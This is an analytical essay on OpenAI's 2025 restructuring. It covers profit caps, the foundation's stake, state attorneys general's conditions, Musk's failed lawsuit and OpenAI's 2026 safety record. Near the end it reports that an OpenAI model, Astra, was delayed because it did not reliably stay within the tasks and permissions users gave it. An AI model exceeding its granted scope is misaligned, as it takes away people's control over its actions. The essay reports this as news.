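As in 2024, Olson wrote that Musk was right despite his motives. His lead lawyer called the announcement a "transparent dodge", arguing that OpenAI would still be transferring charitable assets for private benefit. Olson, however, counted the capped-profit company itself as the first step away from the mission, whereas Musk testified in 2026 that capped investments were compatible with a charity unless the caps were too high, as The Mendocino Voice reported.

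### What the cap was worth

If someone invested $10 million in OpenAI's first round, where returns were capped at 100 times the investment, they could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earned a Snap-like 250 times, or $2.5 billion, the other $1.5 billion would go to the nonprofit. Removing the cap would give that $1.5 billion to the investor instead.

The 100x cap applied only to first-round investors, but Olson wrote as though it covered everyone. That round included the venture firm Khosla Ventures but not Microsoft, as Fortune (2019) reported. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

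Documents from the 2026 trial give figures for two investors. The University of Michigan invested $20 million early on and had a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion, 100 times its investment, according to Particle.news' *Court Filing Shows Michigan’s Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet Targeted $2 Billion*. Microsoft's equivalent was $92 billion, roughly seven times its investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). California Insider adds that the 20% annual increases applied to Microsoft's amount and would more than double it in four years.

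The nonprofit loses more when the cap being removed is lower. If the $10 million investment in Olson's example had been capped at seven times, the investor would have received $70 million and the nonprofit $2.43 billion. Her example therefore understates how much the nonprofit stood to lose, and Microsoft, which she mentioned in a single sentence as an "obvious beneficiary", had far more to gain than she suggested.

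SoftBank is a poor example of an investor held back by a 100x cap. OpenAI would have to be worth $30 trillion for SoftBank to earn 100 times its money on shares bought at a $300 billion valuation. SoftBank may not have had a cap either. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, wrote that every investor's share of future profits was capped "until recently". Olson recognized that SoftBank was unlikely to make a hundredfold return, and said that early investors would benefit more. But OpenAI's 2015 announcement lists two of the three she named, Infosys and Peter Thiel, as donors, and donations earn no return for a cap to limit.

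Her claim that the $300 billion valuation might put some of the earliest investors "within throwing distance" of their limit was better supported. Anyone who invested when OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less would have held a stake worth near 100 times what they paid, before accounting for dilution from later share issues. But the caps limited the profits OpenAI paid out, so a higher valuation alone did not bring investors closer to them.

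The worked example also leaves out the ordinary shares the nonprofit received in exchange. Under the caps, the nonprofit would get almost nothing until investors had received their full amounts, and everything after that. With shares, it gets a fixed fraction from the start. If *C* is the total of all the caps, *V* the total OpenAI eventually pays out and *s* the nonprofit's share, the nonprofit gets *V* − *C* under the old arrangement once *V* exceeds *C*, and *sV* under the new one. The two amounts are equal when *V* = *C*/(1 − *s*).

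The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate by Levine that the caps came to about $272 billion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would get everything above that amount. The 25% share that the press reported in October 2024 would give it the same sum if OpenAI paid out about $363 billion in total. If OpenAI paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would get $75 billion with the shares and $28 billion under the caps. At $1 trillion, it would get $250 billion with the shares and $728 billion under the caps. These figures are rough, and annual increases in the caps would raise the break-even point. Still, the exchange leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse off if OpenAI succeeds on the scale Altman predicts.

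### OpenAI's case

Altman's letter gave three main reasons for the change. OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to supply everyone who wanted to use its systems, and it already had to limit their use. The cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The nonprofit would also own a large stake that grew with the business, which Altman hoped would make it the largest and most effective nonprofit in history.

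The second reason has some merit. If many companies share the market, OpenAI's profits will be smaller, and the nonprofit may well do better with shares than with a claim on profits above caps that are never reached. Olson had argued in February that building AI models was becoming a commodity business. But investors wanted the caps removed, which suggests they thought profits might exceed them. Microsoft's returns were capped at about seven times its investment, and OpenAI could have exceeded that without coming close to dominating the market.

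In a 15 May letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers said "many potential investors" had turned the company down because of its structure. Obsolete, which obtained the letter, pointed out that Bloomberg had reported the October round as oversubscribed. Both can be true, since a round can attract more money than it needs even after some investors decline. If they are, the old structure had made raising money harder but had not yet prevented it.

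Investors took the reversal calmly, as Olson expected. SoftBank's finance chief said that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed". The Information's *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* quoted an investor who called it the "best outcome given the parameters that exist right now", and noted that removing the caps made it possible again for OpenAI to go public.

### Would uncapped investors make OpenAI less careful?

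Olson's prediction of hastier releases is the weakest part of her column. A cap affects what investors want only when returns come close to it, so until then, an investor whose returns are capped at 100 times the investment wants profits to grow as much as anyone else does. In 2024, when the caps were still in place, Jan Leike and William Saunders also complained that safety work was losing out to products. If OpenAI was already rushing, the caps weren't slowing it down much, and removing them might make little difference.

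There is better evidence that money in general affects how people at OpenAI behave. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that there was "zero support" for the idea that employees had backed Altman in November 2023 to protect their financial stakes. A former employee who had signed the letter supporting him told Obsolete that their statement was "a blatant lie", because staff were about to sell shares and had "millions of dollars on the line". But the employees' stakes were capped too. Investors also had more direct ways to apply pressure. For example, the October investors could ask for their money back, and SoftBank could cut its investment by $10 billion.

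The best argument for Olson's prediction concerns extreme outcomes. Once OpenAI's profits are large enough for an investor to reach the cap, that investor gains nothing from further profit and so has little reason to favour a dangerous gamble to increase it. Without a cap, the investor keeps gaining as profits grow. If the most profitable systems are also the most dangerous, the cap would have mattered most for those systems. However, OpenAI's managers and directors decide when to release a model, not its investors, and the May plan also changed the directors' duties.

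### Which safeguards would survive

The *Not for Private Gain* group focused on that change in its follow-up letter, which compared the May plan with the existing structure on six points (Not for Private Gain, 2025). Because OpenAI had published few details, the group assumed that Delaware's standard rules would apply wherever OpenAI had not promised otherwise.

| Safeguard in the existing structure | Under the May plan |
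|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Lost by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce | Lost by default |
| Investors' profits are capped and the nonprofit gets the rest | Lost |
| Most directors are independent | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that is close to AGI | Unknown |

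In a March column reprinted by the Taipei Times, Olson had said that the last of these, Altman's promise to stop work and collaborate, "looks like a pipe dream today".

The group mainly argued that owning votes in a company is different from running it. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business directly through a company it wholly owned. In a PBC, it could at most choose and remove directors, who would have to weigh shareholders' interests no matter who appointed them. If the nonprofit fired them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The attorneys general could supervise the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. That left large shareholders to enforce a PBC's public benefit, and no reported case showed one doing so in the decade since Delaware had created this kind of company.

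OpenAI's lawyers answered one of these concerns in their letter of 15 May, confirming that the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors. Tyler Whitmer, one of the group's signatories, told Obsolete that he was glad of this but called it "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit then had. The lawyers also wrote that the nonprofit would have access to the company's technology, which suggests that the nonprofit would no longer own it. Oreskovic warned that if OpenAI sold shares to raise trillions of dollars, the nonprofit's stake and perhaps its control would shrink unless its shares carried extra votes.

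The group asked the attorneys general to require OpenAI to write a primary duty to the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. It also asked that the nonprofit keep at least its existing powers, or that OpenAI create equally strong and independent oversight. It deliberately left the profit cap out of this second letter because it thought the duty to the mission mattered more, though it warned that ending the cap could transfer extraordinary wealth from the public to investors. Olson had put the cap first. Her emphasis was right about the money the public might lose, but a binding duty to the mission could require directors to delay a profitable release, which a cap could not do. When the attorneys general approved the restructuring that October, they let OpenAI drop the caps but attached conditions, as Obsolete reported.

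## October 2025 to December 2026: the completed restructuring, the trial and the safety record

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI, the foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion, which puts the company at about $500 billion. He said the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", which he compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet.

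The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it more shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That increase would make OpenAI worth at least $5 trillion. OpenAI called the extra shares "significant" but, as thezvi pointed out, did not publish the formula for them.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general of Delaware and California each agreed not to object to the deal in return for commitments, but neither formally approved it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what Kathleen Jennings obtained after a year-long review, for which she hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a fuller agreement that OpenAI signed with Rob Bonta's office.

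The foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. While it holds these shares, only the foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell the company or its main assets, or, with some exceptions, issue shares that vote on directors. Raising huge sums from new investors could therefore shrink the foundation's stake without ending its control.

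On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he attends its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive.

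California also secured continuing supervision. The foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's mission or in who controls it. The office can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and the PBC must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

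In May, Not for Private Gain had warned that six safeguards in the old structure could be lost. Several survived at least in part, including OpenAI's promise to help a safety-minded rival that is close to AGI, which thezvi reported was still in place.

| Safeguard in the old structure | Under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Only on safety and security issues |
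| Leaders have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes for the foundation's directors; for the PBC, through the conditions |
| Investors' profits are capped and the nonprofit gets the rest | Gone; the foundation has 26% and the warrant |
| Most directors are independent | Yes |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The foundation has free access to the PBC's technology |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that is close to AGI | Kept |

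These terms leave some large gaps. Neither state's document defines a safety or security issue, so OpenAI's directors have room to decide when the mission-only rule applies. On all other matters, such as prices and data centres, they weigh shareholders' interests as the directors of any PBC do. The foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, provided it meets its duties and notifies California.

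The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. When the deal closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board, and OpenAI had a year to move one of the seven off the PBC's board. The foundation's power to remove the PBC's directors was therefore held mostly by those same directors. California's remedy was yearly training on their separate duties, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

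Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had tried to in November 2023, and three of the four directors involved lost their seats. Quartz called the control "largely ceremonial" for a company that depends on investors' money and on keeping its staff.

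The blogger thezvi described the financial side of the deal as theft but was much more positive about the terms on control. He thought they were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC, and that they had "real teeth". He would have liked the foundation to be able to appoint and fire the chief executive directly. The final terms require it to act through the PBC's board, which could delay it in a crisis.

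### The terms and Olson's May 2025 column

Olson correctly predicted that a "normal capital structure" would mean unlimited returns for investors. OpenAI confirmed that everyone now holds ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. She was also right that Microsoft would benefit. At closing, its 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, already more, at least on paper, than the old ceiling on its returns. That ceiling was $92 billion before annual increases, according to documents from the 2026 trial.

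Thezvi put the nonprofit's loss from the deal at more than $250 billion and perhaps over $500 billion. If the caps totaled $272 billion, as Matt Levine estimated, the foundation's 26% would leave it $98 billion worse off if OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion. The loss would reach $250 billion at a payout of about $705 billion, and $500 billion at a payout of just over $1 trillion. Thezvi thought Levine's total was too low, and a higher total would make the loss smaller.

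He also questioned whether OpenAI needed to remove the old caps at all, since it could have sold uncapped shares to new investors while leaving earlier investors' caps in place. The October 2024 investors had a right to ask for their money back, but little reason to use it after the company's value had more than doubled. This is a good objection to the argument that OpenAI had to restructure to raise money. It is weaker against the argument that OpenAI needed Microsoft's cooperation, since Quartz noted that the two companies were also renegotiating Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI's technology.

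Olson's claim that OpenAI was pursuing profit "under the guise" of a nonprofit is less convincing, because a committee that can stop a product launch is more than a disguise, even if it never uses that power. The conditions also partly address her worry that OpenAI would release systems with less care for "safety, security and fairness". The mission-only rule covers safety and security but does not mention fairness.

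### Two later columns

Twelve days before the restructuring closed, Olson (2025) returned to OpenAI's financial pressures in *OpenAI’s Porn Pivot Is Problematic — But Lucrative*. Altman had just announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, a decision Olson traced to the cost of AI. In her account, a company that wants to cure cancer raises billions from investors and has to earn them a return. It tries selling AI to businesses, "who struggle to make it useful", and then turns to its 800 million weekly users "with a sex bot". She called this an "ignoble trajectory".

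Altman defended the change as part of the mission. Fortune (2025) reported that he compared it to age-rated films and wrote that giving adults a lot of freedom in how they use AI mattered more as AI became more important in their lives. Read that way, the mission could justify almost any popular product, which lends some support to Olson's 2024 complaint about technology companies' missions.

The episode is poor evidence about the restructuring, though, because OpenAI announced the change while the profit caps were still in force. There were also financial reasons to avoid adult content, and by March 2026 the industry was moving away from it, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

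In her column of 30 April 2026, which ThePrint ran in full as *OpenAI has just the right person to curb its wild spending* (2026), Olson wrote that a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, but that the board's new members were "putting the company under more pressure to deliver investor returns". With OpenAI missing targets for revenue and user growth, they were asking Altman hard questions about his plan to spend more than $600 billion on renting computing power. He had earlier spoken of $1.4 trillion in commitments.

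Olson proposed giving more influence to Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, who had warned that OpenAI might struggle to pay for its computing contracts and was moving too fast towards going public. Altman was aiming to list the company in the last quarter of 2026, but Olson thought the second half of 2027 was more realistic. She reported that Altman had left Friar out of some conversations about data centres, and compared this with how the old board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman and Friar called talk of discord between them "ridiculous".

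In 2024 Olson had called the replacement of directors good for business but a betrayal of OpenAI's goals. In this column she applied a different standard, judging the board mostly by whether it could protect "the company's future shareholders" and hardly mentioning the public. She also revised her view of OpenAI's market. In October she had described business customers as a disappointment, but in April she credited OpenAI's rival Anthropic with a "cleaner focus" on selling to them.

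Olson's evidence does not quite show a nonprofit board working for investors. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a director who cared only about the charity would also worry about $600 billion of spending. A director's duties to the charity and to investors would conflict over a profitable product that was bad for the public, but the column does not describe the board facing that choice.

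The column has one sentence on Musk's lawsuit, which had just gone to trial. Olson cited a Bloomberg Intelligence assessment that OpenAI had "a fair chance of losing".

### The trial of Musk's lawsuit

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Of the 26 claims in Musk's 2024 complaint, two went to the jury against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman. These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the allegation that the defendants had wrongly profited from what Musk gave. A third claim accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company.

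The evidence often embarrassed OpenAI. Vox's *Elon Musk could lose his case against OpenAI* quoted a question from Brockman's diary, written two years after the charity was founded: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the trial, his stake was worth about $30 billion on paper, and he had put no money in. Olson has usually described OpenAI's founders as idealists who strayed from their mission because computing cost so much. The diary suggests that at least one of them was also thinking about his own fortune quite early, although that does not prove he broke a promise to a donor.

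On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. According to FindLaw, he had three years to bring the trust claim and two years to bring the enrichment claim. Because he filed in August 2024, the trust claim could not rest on harm from before August 2021. Musk said he had discovered the broken promises in 2022, but OpenAI produced evidence that he had known by 2021.

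The jury's finding was narrow. Jurors found that the time limit barred the trust claim. As the verdict form instructed, they then skipped the questions about who was at fault and moved to the enrichment claim, which they found was also barred, according to Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits*. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the main one. The jury also never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his case by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

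The jury only advised Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He told his followers that Altman and Brockman had obviously stolen a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!"

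The verdict neither supports nor refutes Olson's claim that Musk was right. The jury found that he sued too late, and no jury or judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. If anything, the jury's view of the timing fits her chronology, in which the move away from the mission began with the capped-profit company of 2019, long before the restructuring.

A ruling on the merits would have decided only whether Musk's gifts created a trust and whether the defendants breached it. It would not have settled Olson's charge of hypocrisy, because OpenAI could be hypocritical without owing Musk anything. Her other complaint, that Microsoft gained what Altman had promised to the world, concerns a loss to the public, whom the attorneys general represent.

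The two attorneys general remain free to act. Bonta's agreement not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. Before the verdict, Vox suggested that damaging evidence from the trial might persuade the attorneys general to revisit their deals, whatever the jury decided. It also reported that a federal judge would have been very unlikely to overturn those deals.

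### Whether OpenAI became less careful

Olson's prediction that uncapped profits would make OpenAI hastier is hard to test. The events of 2026 are some evidence of how careful the company was, but very little evidence of why, because there is no OpenAI with capped profits to compare it with, and the year after the restructuring also brought much more capable models and fierce competition.

In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025, gives only the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, noticed the change and said it signalled a higher priority for profit than for safety.

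Gioino wrote that every earlier filing had contained the word "safely". By her own list, only those two did, though the others mentioned "safe" AI. The new wording also matches the purpose in OpenAI's 2020 articles of incorporation, so the change in the tax form did not alter the directors' legal duties. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal". The other deletion supports Olson's argument at least as strongly, because freedom from the need for financial return had been part of OpenAI's founding promise.

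Ebrahim also argued that if the mission does not mention safety, it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The mission-only rule does not fully solve this, because it requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions but does not specify how cautious to be. Jennings's office did describe the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, which would help Delaware if it had to argue in court that the mission covers safety.

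The second piece of evidence is the resignation of David Robinson, who joined OpenAI in 2023 and led the team that wrote its public safety documentation. He announced his departure in The Atlantic in October 2026. He had arrived sceptical of both AI enthusiasts and doomsayers, but after three years he could no longer rule out catastrophic risks, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He wanted governments to regulate advanced AI as strictly as they regulate aviation and nuclear power.

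*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of how OpenAI handled safety, so his judgement deserves weight. But Jan Leike and others had left with similar complaints in 2024, while the profit caps were still in place. Robinson worked under both structures and proposed regulating the whole industry, which suggests that he did not see OpenAI's shareholding as the main problem.

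Some evidence supported OpenAI's reply. In late September 2026, the company held back a new model, Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", meaning that it did not reliably stay within the tasks and permissions people had given it (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

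A company that cared only about speed would probably not have waited those seven weeks, so the delay counts against the simplest version of Olson's prediction. But businesses would be reluctant to trust their systems to a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to wait. A better test of the new structure would be a case in which OpenAI's managers wanted to release a profitable model and the foundation's safety committee stopped them.
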